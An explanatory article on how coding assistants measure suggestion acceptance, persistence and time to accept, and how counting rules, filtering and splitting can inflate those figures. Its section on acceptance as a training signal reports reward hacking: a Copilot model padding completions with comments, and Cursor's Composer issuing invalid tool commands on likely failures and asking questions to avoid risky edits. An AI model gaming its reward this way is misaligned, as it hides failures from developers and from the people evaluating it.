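# Suggestion acceptance rates and code persistence as measures of developer engagement

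## What coding assistants record when a developer accepts code

An AI coding assistant predicts what a developer might type next and displays the prediction in the editor as a suggestion. The best-known example is GitHub Copilot, which appeared in 2021 as an add-on to Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). The developer accepts or declines each suggestion, and the assistant sends a record of that choice to its maker and, in some companies, to the employer. Such automatic records of user actions are called telemetry.

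Two common measures of developer engagement come from coding assistants' telemetry. The acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that developers accept, and persistence is whether the accepted code is still in the file some time later. Vendors cite these measures as evidence that their tools are useful. Managers use them to check whether anyone uses the licences they pay for, and some researchers try to infer from them how closely developers examine the code they accept. All these uses depend on what the tool records when a developer accepts a suggestion.

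### From pause to Tab

The process usually starts when a developer pauses while typing. The tool then applies a rule of thumb to check whether a completion might fit, for instance because the cursor is not in the middle of a word. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, GitHub's own study of Copilot, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) call a moment that passes this check an "opportunity".

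VS Code's *Open Source AI Editor* (2025) describes the steps that follow in a recent version of Copilot. The extension first checks whether the developer is typing along with a suggestion already on screen. If so, it can leave that suggestion up. If not, it looks for a stored suggestion that still fits, then for an unfinished request from the previous keystroke. If it finds neither, it builds a prompt from the current file, the other open files and the workspace, and sends it to a language model. It then adjusts the output to match the file's style, indentation and syntax, and determines whether to show one line or several. The 2022 version of Copilot dropped a request if the developer had moved on before the model was ready.

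A suggestion that reaches the screen appears at the cursor as dimmed grey text, called ghost text. In VS Code, the developer can press Tab to insert it, press Escape to dismiss it, use a keyboard shortcut to accept only the next word, or keep typing. *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied the August 2022 version of Copilot, which counted typing anything that differed from the suggestion as a rejection, the same as pressing Escape. VS Code now also proposes edits elsewhere in the file, such as updating calls to a function that has just gained a parameter. Pressing Tab once moves the cursor to the proposed edit, and pressing it again accepts the edit.

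Tools differ in which responses to a suggestion they count as an acceptance. For *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) built a Copilot-like tool called Clover for a university programming course. Some students read a suggestion and then typed it out by hand, which Clover logged as a "slow accept"; 34 of the 55 students did this at least once. Students also pressed Tab and immediately edited the line about as often (17.7 times on average) as they pressed Tab and left it alone (17.1 times). Clover counted typing out a suggestion as an acceptance, and pressing Tab and then editing as a rejection. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) at JetBrains, which makes code editors, count every press of Tab as an acceptance, whatever happens next. The two tools would therefore record different totals for the same work.

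### What the log holds and what it lacks

The system that Mozannar and colleagues used logged an entry (*t*, *A*, *P*, *S*) whenever Copilot displayed a suggestion or the developer accepted it, rejected it or browsed through alternatives. *t* is the time since the session began, *A* is the action, and *P* and *S* are features of the prompt and of the suggestion. If one entry records "shown" at 41.2 seconds and the next records "accepted" at 43.0 seconds, the time to accept is 1.8 seconds. The two entries don't record what the developer did in between.

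Other logs record more. At Copilot's launch in 2021, GitHub listed among the data it collected the cursor position, snippets of code, the suggestions themselves, the model's confidence and latency, the user's approximate location, and whether accepted code persisted. The JetBrains logs contain several hundred features per completion event, including the user's typing speed. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes an extension that records the lengths of the prompt and suggestion, the time to accept or reject, and the outcome. Every minute, the extension also records a summary of typing speed, pauses and movement between files. The company log used in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) also includes the editor's name and version and how long each suggestion took to generate.

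Employers often get less detailed data. GitHub now offers companies a per-user report with one record per named user for each reporting period. It gives totals such as prompts sent, suggestions accepted and lines added, but not time to accept. Companies can also collect more detailed records of agent sessions, but these leave out prompts, responses and tool arguments by default, according to GitHub's *OpenTelemetry for agent monitoring*.

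None of these fields records where the developer was looking or what they were thinking. Mozannar and colleagues point out that the logged events are instants, while activities such as double-checking a suggestion happen between them. A developer who read the line twice and one who was looking at a phone can leave identical entries. Adding typing speed and pauses helps only a little, because these still describe what the hands did. To learn what happened between events, the researchers had 21 programmers watch recordings of their own sessions and label each stretch; they left eye-tracking to future work. One label was for accepting a suggestion without fully verifying it, with the intention of verifying it later. When developers defer checking in this way, much of their reading happens after the last timestamp used to calculate the time to accept.

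### The funnel in 2022

Adding up the entries over several weeks gives what product teams call a funnel, a series of stages that each have a smaller count than the one before. Ziegler and colleagues published one covering four weeks of use by 2,047 Copilot users in early 2022. The average user had about 13,085 opportunities, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 of them. So about 14% of opportunities led to a displayed suggestion, and developers accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw. Per hour of active use, they saw about 22 suggestions and accepted about six. Accepted suggestions averaged roughly 53 characters.

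The averages overstate what a typical user did because a few people used the tool very heavily. The median user accepted 293 suggestions, and the heaviest user accepted 5,851. The sample was also selective. GitHub emailed 17,420 users of the free preview who had agreed to receive messages, and the funnel covers only those who answered a survey about their productivity. Their acceptance rate was slightly higher than that of Copilot users overall.

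These 2022 numbers are dated. Copilot then ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 tuned on public source code, and the study covered only code completion. More recently, de Moor and colleagues report that 31% of JetBrains' requests to its model lead to a displayed suggestion and that developers accept 31% of those by pressing Tab, or roughly one request in ten. The acceptance rate is close to Copilot's in 2022, but the display rate has no counterpart in GitHub's funnel, which starts from opportunities rather than requests.

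### One timeline, from milliseconds to months

The main measures describe different points in the life of the same piece of code.

| When | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds after display | Time to accept | The time between a suggestion appearing on screen and the keystroke or click that accepts it |
| At the keystroke, totalled over days or weeks | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions divided by shown suggestions |
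| Seconds to minutes after acceptance | Persistence | Whether accepted code is still in the file, unchanged or nearly so, after a set time in the editor |
| Days to months after merging | Survival | How long code stays unmodified after developers have merged it into a project |

Dwell time is similar to time to accept, but it runs until the developer takes any action, including rejecting the suggestion. In its 2022 study, GitHub measured persistence by checking the file at four points between 30 seconds and ten minutes after acceptance.

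The vocabulary is not settled. VS Code's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* lists an "edit survival" event, which measures at intervals how much AI-generated code remains after the developer accepts it. Because this is measured in the editor, it is a form of persistence by the definitions above. Measuring survival after merging requires the project's version history. An ordinary version history records the author and date of each change but has no standard field for whether a line came from a Tab press, so linking accepted suggestions to merged code takes extra work.

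### What now counts as acceptance

In the 2022 funnel, accepting meant taking an inline completion into the file. Assistants have since gained chat windows and coding agents, AI systems that carry out a programming task over many steps, editing files and running commands. The acts that developers, vendors or researchers may now treat as acceptance include:

- pressing Tab on ghost text or on a proposed edit, or taking only the next word or line of a suggestion;
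- applying code from a chat answer, which in GitHub's count covers "apply to file", "insert at cursor", "insert into terminal" and the Copy button;
- keeping an agent's edit, either for a whole file or for one block of changed lines;
- merging a pull request, a proposed set of changes, that an agent has written.

What counts as an acceptance is partly arbitrary. GitHub counts one when a developer clicks the Copy button under a chat answer, but not when the developer selects the same code and presses Ctrl+C. It reports merged agent pull requests in a separate field from acceptances, though merging an agent's finished work is the closest equivalent to pressing Tab to accept a suggestion. The accepted changes also vary widely in size, from an inline suggestion that may be half a line to a pull request that can change dozens of files.

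GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that agents often edit files without the user explicitly accepting the changes. In its sample record, an agent added 2,342 lines and the acceptance count was zero.

### Two meanings of engagement

VS Code's list of agent metrics groups copying, inserting and applying code as "user engagement actions". This vendor uses "engagement" to mean product use. GitHub's guide for administrators describes it as how often developers use the tool and how many of its features they use, and gives the average number of chat requests per active user as an example.

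Since May 2026, GitHub has also sorted users into phases of adoption (*Copilot usage metrics API adds cohorts for AI adoption*). It counts developers as engaged with a feature after they use it on two separate days out of 28. Developers who use inline completions or agent edits in the editor are in the "code first" phase. Those who use one of GitHub's separate agent products are "agent first", and those who use two or more are "multi-agent".

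If engagement means attention, the rules produce some odd results. A developer who asks Copilot questions every day, reads the answers closely and then writes the code by hand is a "passive user", though GitHub explains that the label does not mean inactivity. If a company has Copilot review pull requests automatically, a developer whose pull requests get these reviews on two days counts as "agent first", even if they act on none of the comments. This may be a reasonable way to count for an administrator deciding how many licences to renew, but it does not show whether anyone read the code.

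GitHub also recommends using the trend in acceptance rates to judge whether developers trust Copilot's output. More trust can mean less attention, because a developer who trusts a tool completely has little reason to check its work.

Researchers more often use "engagement" to mean how much the developer reads and thinks about the code the tool produced. Hutchison and colleagues tried to test this directly with 55 students, who worked on a Java exercise for up to an hour. Clover occasionally displayed a line that did not fit the student's goal, such as `count--` where the program needed `count++`. Students, who had not been warned, failed the check if they accepted the line and passed if they rejected it. Those who used Tab to accept a larger share of suggestions tended to fail more of these checks, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match.

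Part of that correlation comes from how the two measures are built. The planted lines count toward the acceptance rate, and a student who accepted every suggestion would have a high acceptance rate and fail every check. The correlation was still not guaranteed, because students who accepted many good lines and refused the bad ones would have weakened it. There were evidently too few of them to do so. The students were beginners working with single-line suggestions, so the figure may not carry over to professionals.

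Understanding code takes more than paying attention to it. A developer who understands code can say what it does, predict its behaviour and change it correctly. A student who rejects `count--` has noticed that something is wrong with one line, which is some evidence of attention, but might still be unable to explain the loop around it. Measuring understanding requires asking developers to do these tasks, and an acceptance log doesn't include such a test.

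## How the acceptance rate is calculated and what can raise it

The acceptance rate is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown. To calculate it, an analyst has to choose a unit, decide which suggestions count as shown, and decide how to combine data from heavy users and people who barely used the tool. Each choice can change the rate by several percentage points even when developers' behavior stays the same.

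### Units, display times and averages

A developer who accepts a one-line suggestion and rejects a nine-line one has accepted half of the suggestions but only a tenth of the lines. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of gap in Copilot use at a business-data company with about 400 developers. Over 26 days in late 2024, the developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines.

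Developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, so the average accepted suggestion contributed about 60% as many lines as the average shown suggestion contained. Developers probably accept short suggestions more often. The company also counts a partial acceptance as a full one, so someone who takes the first line of a ten-line suggestion adds one acceptance to the suggestion count and presumably only one line to the line count.

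Whether acceptance is counted by suggestion or by line can affect whether Copilot appears to work better in one editor than another. Zoominfo's developers mostly used VS Code or a JetBrains editor, and they accepted a similar share of suggestions in both. Counted by line, the acceptance rate was about 50% higher in VS Code, where suggestions also had fewer lines on average.

The denominator also needs a rule for which suggestions count, because ghost text often appears and vanishes while a developer keeps typing. In *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale*, Murali, Maddila and colleagues (2024) counted a suggestion from CodeCompose, Meta's in-house coding assistant, only if it stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, so that the developer had a chance to see and understand it. Under that rule, 16,000 developers accepted 22% of 4.5 million suggestions.

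Suppose a tool displays 100 suggestions, developers accept 20, and 20 of the rejected ones disappear in under 750 milliseconds. The acceptance rate is 20% if every suggestion counts and 25% if the rule excludes those 20 rejected ones. Read literally, the rule also excludes any suggestion that a developer accepted in less than 750 milliseconds. Researchers studying attention would want to keep those suggestions, because developers had the least time to read them before accepting.

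The acceptance rate also depends on how it is averaged across developers. If one developer accepts 400 of 1,000 suggestions and another accepts 10 of 100, the pooled rate, which is the share of all suggestions that were accepted, is 410 out of 1,100, or 37%. The average of their personal rates, 40% and 10%, is 25%. In the 2022 Copilot data from Ziegler and colleagues, the pooled rate was 27%, the mean of the personal rates was 26%, and the median, which describes a typical user, was 24%. A pooled rate above the mean implies that people who saw more suggestions also tended to accept a slightly larger share of them. The gap would be wider at a company with a few enthusiasts and many reluctant users.

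### Why published rates cannot be ranked

Reported acceptance rates differ even for the same tool in the same year. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used two weeks of logs from 535 people at Microsoft who wrote Python with the 2022 version of Copilot. It reports an acceptance rate of 21.4% and warns that this does not represent Copilot's average. The paper's totals, 33,523 acceptances from 168,807 shown suggestions, give 19.9%, so the 21.4% probably uses a different denominator or averages over people or sessions. GitHub's figure for its surveyed users in 2022 was 27%.

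| Source | Tool and users | Rate | How they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Copilot, 2,047 survey respondents | 27% | All acceptances divided by all shown suggestions |
| Mozannar and colleagues | Copilot, 535 Python users at Microsoft | 21.4% | Shown suggestions; totals give 19.9% |
| Murali and colleagues | CodeCompose, 16,000 Meta engineers | 22% | Only suggestions on screen for at least 750 milliseconds |
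| Bakal and colleagues | Copilot, about 400 Zoominfo developers | 33% or 20% | By suggestion or by line; partial acceptances count in full |
| de Moor and colleagues | JetBrains cloud completion | 31% | Every press of Tab divided by shown suggestions |

The suggestions also differ. CodeCompose stops generating at the end of a line, while Copilot can propose several lines at once. Developers dismiss Copilot's proposed edits more often than its completions at the cursor, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by teams at Microsoft. A vendor that adds edit suggestions to its product could therefore lower its overall acceptance rate without making its existing suggestions worse.

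Researchers compare acceptance rates across tools even though the counting rules differ widely. Murali and colleagues call their 22% comparable to the rates at Google and GitHub. Bakal and colleagues find their figures in line with other companies' and wonder why different tools should agree. The agreement may well be a coincidence, since two tools with the same published rate could have quite different rates under a common rule.

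The acceptance rate is fairest for comparing versions of the same tool, under the same counting rules and with similar people doing similar work. Vendors do this with A/B tests, which give two versions of a tool to different groups of users at the same time. Ziegler and colleagues recommend the acceptance rate for comparing small changes to a model and consider it less valid when the way the tool operates changes significantly.

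### What moves the rate besides the code

The programming language can affect the acceptance rate. At Meta, developers accepted 22% of suggestions in Python, 20% in C++ and 17% in Rust. At Zoominfo, the rates ran from about 14% to 32%, with HTML, CSS, JSON and SQL below general-purpose languages such as Java and Python, and the researchers don't know why. The effect differs between datasets, so an analyst can't remove it by subtracting a constant. In GitHub's 2022 data, TypeScript had a lower rate than JavaScript or Python, but at Zoominfo its rate was among the highest.

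A change in what people work on can change the acceptance rate and be mistaken for a change in the tool. For example, a team that accepts 30% of its Python suggestions and 15% of its JSON suggestions has an overall rate of 22.5% if it sees equal numbers of each. If Python grows to four fifths of the suggestions, the overall rate rises to 27%, even though the team's rate for each language has not changed.

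Acceptance rates also vary with the time of the week. Among US users in 2022, the average rate was 23.5% at weekends, 23% on weekday evenings and nights, and 21.2% during working hours. Ziegler and colleagues used a regression to separate two possible explanations, that people behave differently when they are off work and that different people are coding on different things. Users whose activity was most concentrated on weekdays had rates about 3.5 percentage points below those whose activity was least concentrated on weekdays. Whether a suggestion arrived on a weekday made a difference of only 0.4 points.

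The rate did depend on whether the user normally coded at that time, by up to about two points. Someone who usually works on weekdays accepts a smaller share of suggestions in a rare Saturday session, even though the average rate rises at weekends. So most of the weekend rise seems to come from a change in who is coding. Zoominfo's rate also usually rose at weekends in 2024, possibly for the same reason, although nobody there has checked.

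A developer's record predicts the next decision quite well. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* analysed about 66,000 suggestions shown to 113 developers at a large technology company. Its model predicted each outcome before the suggestion appeared. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, it was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 88.3% without the developer's acceptance ratio over the previous week, and to 82.6% without the editor's version number.

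The version number was a proxy for the version of the underlying language model, which the company kept confidential, so this predictor may partly reflect the quality of the suggested code. Simple features of the suggestion, such as its length and its similarity to the preceding code, did not differ enough between accepted and rejected suggestions to pass the study's tests. But none of these features measured whether the code was correct, and the researchers note that the log can't show how well a suggestion matches the developer's intent, so the results don't show that developers ignore quality.

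*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* also found that the recent acceptance ratio was the strongest predictor, this time for an assistant used at a research centre. Fast, steady typing and frequent use of the editor's quick fixes were associated with fewer acceptances. The researchers describe a "momentum effect", in which accepting a suggestion makes further acceptance more likely. Another possible explanation is that some people and tasks have consistently high rates, and the recent ratio helps a model identify them. Only nine people used the assistant regularly, so differences between individuals could account for much of the pattern.

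What the developer is doing when the suggestion arrives may matter even more. Mozannar and colleagues used data from the 21 programmers who had labelled recordings of their own sessions. Adding these labels to a model that used only the log raised its accuracy in predicting acceptance from 61.9% to 83.6%. Some of the improvement may come from labels that reveal the outcome, since the participants applied them afterwards and one label describes a way of accepting a suggestion. Even so, a gain of more than 20 points suggests that acceptance depends on more than the suggestion and the surrounding code.

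Timing alone can have a large effect on the acceptance rate. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025), developers accepted 4.9% of suggestions shown without delay, 15.4% with a fixed delay, and 18.6% with a delay that adapted to their behaviour. The three phases ran one after another, so other things could have changed between them. But a threefold increase is plausible, because a delay gives developers time to resume typing, which keeps many badly timed suggestions out of the denominator.

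### Cutting suggestions in half

In GitHub's 2022 study, Ziegler and colleagues also described a hypothetical tool that would inflate the measure by cutting each suggestion in half and offering the two parts one after the other.

Suppose a tool shows 100 suggestions and developers accept 30, an acceptance rate of 30%. The vendor then splits every suggestion in half and shows the second half only after the developer accepts the first. Developers see 100 first halves and accept the same 30, then see 30 second halves and accept all of them. They have now accepted 60 of 130 suggestions, a rate of 46%. The files contain the same code as before, but the developers pressed Tab twice as often.

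The trick works because a rejected suggestion still counts once, while an accepted one now counts twice. In general, if the original rate is *r* and the vendor cuts each suggestion into *k* pieces, the new rate is

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Starting from 30%, three pieces give 56% and five give 68%. With enough pieces the rate approaches 100%.

Splitting two-line suggestions into single lines can raise the acceptance rate even when the rate is calculated by lines. Suppose a tool shows 100 two-line suggestions and developers accept 30 of them. They have accepted 60 of 200 lines, or 30%. If the tool instead shows each second line only after developers accept the first, the same choices give 60 of 130 lines, or about 46%, because the second lines of the 70 rejected suggestions never appear. The total amount of accepted code stays the same.

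In the example, developers accept the first half exactly when they would have accepted the whole. In practice they might accept it more often, because the first line of a suggestion can be right when the rest is wrong. If 40 developers accept the first half and 30 of them then accept the second, the rate is 70 acceptances out of 140 suggestions, or 50%. The split then has some benefit, because ten developers got a usable half that they would otherwise have rejected along with the rest.

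Mozannar and colleagues tested whether optimising for acceptance would favour fragments of this kind. They trained a model on Copilot logs to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion. They gave it correct solutions to 164 Python exercises, cut off at every possible point, and checked which length had the highest predicted acceptance. The full solution would have been the ideal choice.

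When the prompt contained only the description of the exercise, the preferred lengths were spread almost evenly. When it also contained the first line or more of the solution, the model preferred a fragment from the first fifth of the remaining text in over 60 exercises. In at least 40 of them it preferred a single token (a word or part of a word). The researchers note that Copilot may have shown mostly short suggestions, and the model could have learned its preference from them.

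Current products use something close to the two-step display, but for a different reason. The newest Copilot model can propose several related edits in one response. The editor shows the first, stores the others, and displays the next as soon as the developer accepts, a pattern that *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* calls "tab-tab-tab". Storing the edits avoids a wait for another response, and edits in different places need separate decisions. But one response can now produce several acceptances, and the later edits appear mainly to developers who have just accepted one. Comparisons of acceptance rates before and after such a change have to account for both effects.

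### Hiding the suggestions that would fail

A vendor can also raise the rate by predicting which suggestions developers will reject and not showing them. This has a much better justification than splitting, because reading a bad suggestion takes time. Mozannar and colleagues worked out when a suggestion is worth that time. Their rule compares the developer's chance of accepting with a threshold:

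threshold = (*V* + *L*) ÷ (*W* − *E*)

- *V* is the expected time the developer spends checking the suggestion.
- *L* is the expected time lost waiting for the tool to produce it. If the developer isn't waiting, this is zero.
- *W* is the expected time needed to write the code after rejecting the suggestion.
- *E* is the expected time spent editing the suggestion after accepting it.

The tool should hide the suggestion if the chance of acceptance is below the threshold. The rule assumes that writing the code takes longer than editing an accepted suggestion.

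The reasoning is simplest if writing the code after rejecting a suggestion takes as long as writing it without one. Showing a suggestion always adds *V* + *L* to the developer's time. With probability *p*, the developer accepts it and replaces the writing time *W* with the shorter editing time *E*, which saves *W* − *E*. The average saving from acceptance is therefore *p*(*W* − *E*), and the suggestion saves time overall only when *p* is above the threshold (*V* + *L*)/(*W* − *E*).

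For example, suppose checking takes three seconds, waiting takes one, writing the code by hand would take 30 and editing the suggestion would take ten. The threshold is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. If the code would take two minutes to write and 20 seconds to edit, the threshold drops to 4 ÷ 100, or 4%. A long suggestion can be worth showing even when the developer will probably reject it, but a filter designed only to raise the acceptance rate would hide it.

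In practice, the researchers couldn't estimate the times. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation. They instead built a filter that predicts each suggestion's chance of acceptance and hides those below a fixed cut-off, then applied it to past Copilot logs. The most aggressive version they reported would have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions. Developers had accepted 8.7% of those hidden suggestions.

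The paper estimates that the filter would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, and calls this a likely overestimate. Its own figures imply a rate of about 38%. Out of 100 suggestions, developers accepted 22.5. The filter would have hidden 52.9, including about 4.6 that developers had accepted, leaving 17.9 acceptances among 47.1 shown suggestions. The rate would therefore rise by more than two thirds even though a fifth of the acceptances would be lost. The researchers cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

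Live tests show a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. De Moor and colleagues compared users with and without a filter, and found that it raised the acceptance rate by 47% in Java, 33% in Python and 48% in Kotlin. The share of all typed code that came from completions fell by 10%, 14% and 14% respectively. None of these falls was statistically significant, though with groups of roughly 60 to 150 people the test could easily have missed a real one. The share did fall in all three languages, which agrees with the team's earlier analysis of logged data.

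Filtering alone cannot explain the most impressive published rise in acceptance rate. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, the rate went from 18.4% to 34.2% after the tool began withholding 35% of requests. Even if every withheld request would have ended in a rejection, spreading the same acceptances over 65% as many suggestions would have raised the rate only to about 28%. The other six points or so must have another source. The study compared one period with a later one, so the tasks may have changed, or the users may have become more familiar with the tool. They may also have become more receptive because it interrupted them less.

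### Higher rates, similar numbers of acceptances

When a vendor announces a higher acceptance rate, readers can check for this effect if the vendor also reports how many suggestions it showed:

accepted suggestions = opportunities × share of opportunities with a suggestion × acceptance rate

GitHub published both changes for three 2025 versions of the Copilot model that proposes a developer's next edit. *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a report from the trade news site C# Corner, gives the equivalent figures for Tab, the completion model in the AI code editor Cursor. The last column shows the product of the two changes.

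| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | about +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | about 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | about −4.5% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | about +1% |

For GitHub's November release, the calculation is 0.755 × 1.265 = 0.955. This assumes that both percentages are relative changes and that the number of opportunities stayed the same. The first assumption is fairly safe, because if GitHub meant percentage points, its three increases would total almost 60 points, which is hard to believe given the rates in other studies.

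The second assumption is less certain, because a developer who gets no suggestion keeps typing and soon creates another opportunity for one. de Moor and colleagues found that a model designed to block about 20% of completion requests reduced the number of generated completions by only 13.8%. If GitHub's November release led to 5% more opportunities, that would cancel out the small loss in accepted suggestions.

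With that allowance, the later releases seem to have left the number of acceptances roughly unchanged, but they were probably still improvements. Suppose developers had been seeing 1,000 next-edit suggestions and accepting 200. After the November release they would see 755 and accept 191, so they would read and reject 564 suggestions instead of 800. GitHub made the model suggest edits less often because developers had complained about too many suggestions, and the rate at which they hid suggestions fell by 25.6%. The 26.5% rise in the acceptance rate reflects fewer interruptions, not a matching increase in the code Copilot contributes.

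Changes to the editor can reduce interruptions. In one Copilot experiment, the editor stopped bringing back suggestions that the developer had already ignored, while the model stayed the same. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that dismissed suggestions per user fell by 22.4%. If a tool counts each reappearance as a newly shown suggestion, this change would also raise the acceptance rate.

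### Acceptance as a training signal

Vendors have also used acceptances to train the models that generate suggestions. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its outputs receive a higher numerical reward. In the online version, the reward comes from people using the product. The tool shows a suggestion, the developer accepts or rejects it, and the training system updates the model and sends the new version to users.

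Cursor trained its 2025 Tab model this way, frequently releasing new versions and collecting live responses to each, according to C# Corner. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the open-source project RLinf, describes the same loop. Acceptance is the reward, and an A/B test checks whether the new model has a higher acceptance rate before it goes into production. Because training and the final test both rely on acceptance, a model that had drifted towards tiny, safe suggestions could do well on both.

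The reward also determines how often the model makes a suggestion. Suppose an accepted suggestion scores three points, a rejected one loses one point, and showing nothing scores zero. A suggestion with a 25% chance of acceptance then scores zero on average, since 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. Training will push the model to show suggestions above 25% and withhold those below. A larger penalty for rejection raises both the cut-off and the acceptance rate. This is a form of selective display in which the cut-off is built into the model.

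GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the original Copilot "was optimized for the highest acceptance rate possible". The company came to think that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions, and feedback from developers supported that view. It therefore added other targets, chiefly accepted and retained characters, which count the accepted text that is still in the file at a later check. Making suggestions shorter does not in itself raise that count. The model that GitHub announced in the post had a 12% higher acceptance rate than its predecessor and 20% more accepted and retained characters.

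An early version trained with reinforcement learning then had the opposite problem, producing completions that were too long and padded with comments. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its makers did not intend. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments. It doesn't say in its post which part of the reward had encouraged them, so blaming the retained-character target would be a guess. That target could still encourage padding, because comments add characters and developers have little reason to delete text that can't break the program.

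Cursor has since extended live training from completions to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests before release. In an A/B test, agent edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

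Cursor encountered two cases of reward hacking while training Composer. The training system originally discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures weren't counted. Cursor fixed this by treating the discarded examples as negative ones. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The number of edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

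Both tricks improve the score by removing likely failures from the count, as with the inflated acceptance rates above. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users, who are trying to get something done and will object. Their argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and a developer may never notice, let alone object to, slightly fewer or shorter suggestions.

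Microsoft's latest Copilot model relies less on developers' responses for its training. A separate language model grades each proposed edit on criteria such as whether it is correct and whether it is needed. Microsoft then uses acceptances and dismissals among its measures in A/B tests. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* reports that in the last of these tests, the new model and editor settings reduced dismissed suggestions by about 10% per user. Accepted and retained characters also appeared to fall slightly. Neither change was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of comparisons, so it is unclear whether developers were spared some bad suggestions or also lost some good ones.

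## What happens between seeing a suggestion and accepting it

Time to accept is easy to calculate from two timestamps, but it does not reliably measure how long developers spend reading a suggestion. They also read code after accepting it, and they may be thinking about something else while the suggestion is on screen.

### Starting and stopping the clock

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar and colleagues label the time of each step. The tool collects the surrounding code at *t*. The suggestion appears at *t* + *τ*, where *τ* is the model's latency, and the developer acts at *t*′. The time to accept is therefore *t*′ − (*t* + *τ*).

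An analyst who knows only when the tool sent its request will count the model's latency as part of the decision time. If the model takes 0.8 seconds and the developer presses Tab 1.2 seconds after the suggestion appears, the decision will seem to have taken two seconds. Switching to a faster model would then make developers look hastier, even if they behaved as before.

| Interval | Starts when | Ends when |
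|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | Something triggers a request | The model responds |
| Time to display | Something triggers a request | The suggestion appears |
| Time to accept | The suggestion appears | The developer accepts it |
| Dwell time | The suggestion appears | The developer takes any action |

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* defines the first two of these intervals for Microsoft's A/B tests. Its list of key metrics does not include how long developers take to decide.

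Latency also affects which suggestions developers see, and therefore which decisions can be timed. In one of Microsoft's tests, reverting to an older method of speeding up the model made suggestions appear 11.4% later on average. Users saw 8.4% fewer suggestions and accepted 7.9% fewer, so the acceptance rate barely changed. Presumably many developers kept typing before the slower suggestions were ready, so those suggestions never appeared.

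Copilot now shows the most relevant part of a suggestion as soon as it arrives and then reveals the rest, so the time to accept can be measured from when the first line appears or from when the last one does. If the first line appears 0.3 seconds after the request, the last line after 1.5 seconds, and the developer presses Tab after 2.0 seconds, the time to accept is 1.7 seconds from the first line or 0.5 seconds from the last. This gradual display also affects whether developers accept suggestions. When Microsoft turned it off, users saw 6.5% fewer suggestions and accepted 10.2% fewer.

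The better starting point depends on whether people read code while it is still appearing. In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 53 people reading short Java programs and got usable data from 44. Some programs appeared all at once, and others built up gradually at roughly reading speed. With gradual display, readers' eyes rested on fewer spots for longer and jumped back to earlier code less often.

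That pace was artificially slow, at three to five tokens a second. Current models can produce about 100. 60% of participants said that with the AI tools they normally use, they wait for the code to finish appearing before they read it. For them, reading time measured from the appearance of the first line would include this wait, which is probably short for a one-line completion and long for a 50-line answer in a chat window. The experiment didn't cover the decision to accept, since participants could only look at the screen.

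Measured dwell time may also end before the student has finished reading. Hutchison and colleagues stop the clock at the start of any action, including running the program or clicking elsewhere. If a student copies a suggestion out by hand, the clock stops at the first keystroke, although the student is presumably still reading. After excluding one student whose average was three standard deviations from the mean, the researchers found that average dwell time per student ranged from 1.7 to 39.1 seconds, with a mean of 12.2.

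Clover's suggestions were only one line long, so students probably spent much of the 12 seconds on each one thinking about the exercise rather than reading. The interface can also lengthen dwell time. Copilot's completion system removes ghost text when the cursor moves, but its separate next-edit suggestions stay on screen, so their dwell time can be longer even if developers pay them no more attention.

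### Coffee breaks and quick successions

Time to accept includes any time the developer spends away from the keyboard. In the logs of 535 Copilot users that Mozannar and colleagues analysed, a session ended only after more than 30 minutes without an event. If someone took a 20-minute break and then accepted a suggestion that was still on screen, the time to accept would be 20 minutes. Adding that one value to 99 acceptances of two seconds each would raise the mean from two seconds to 14. The median would stay at two seconds, which is a good reason to report medians.

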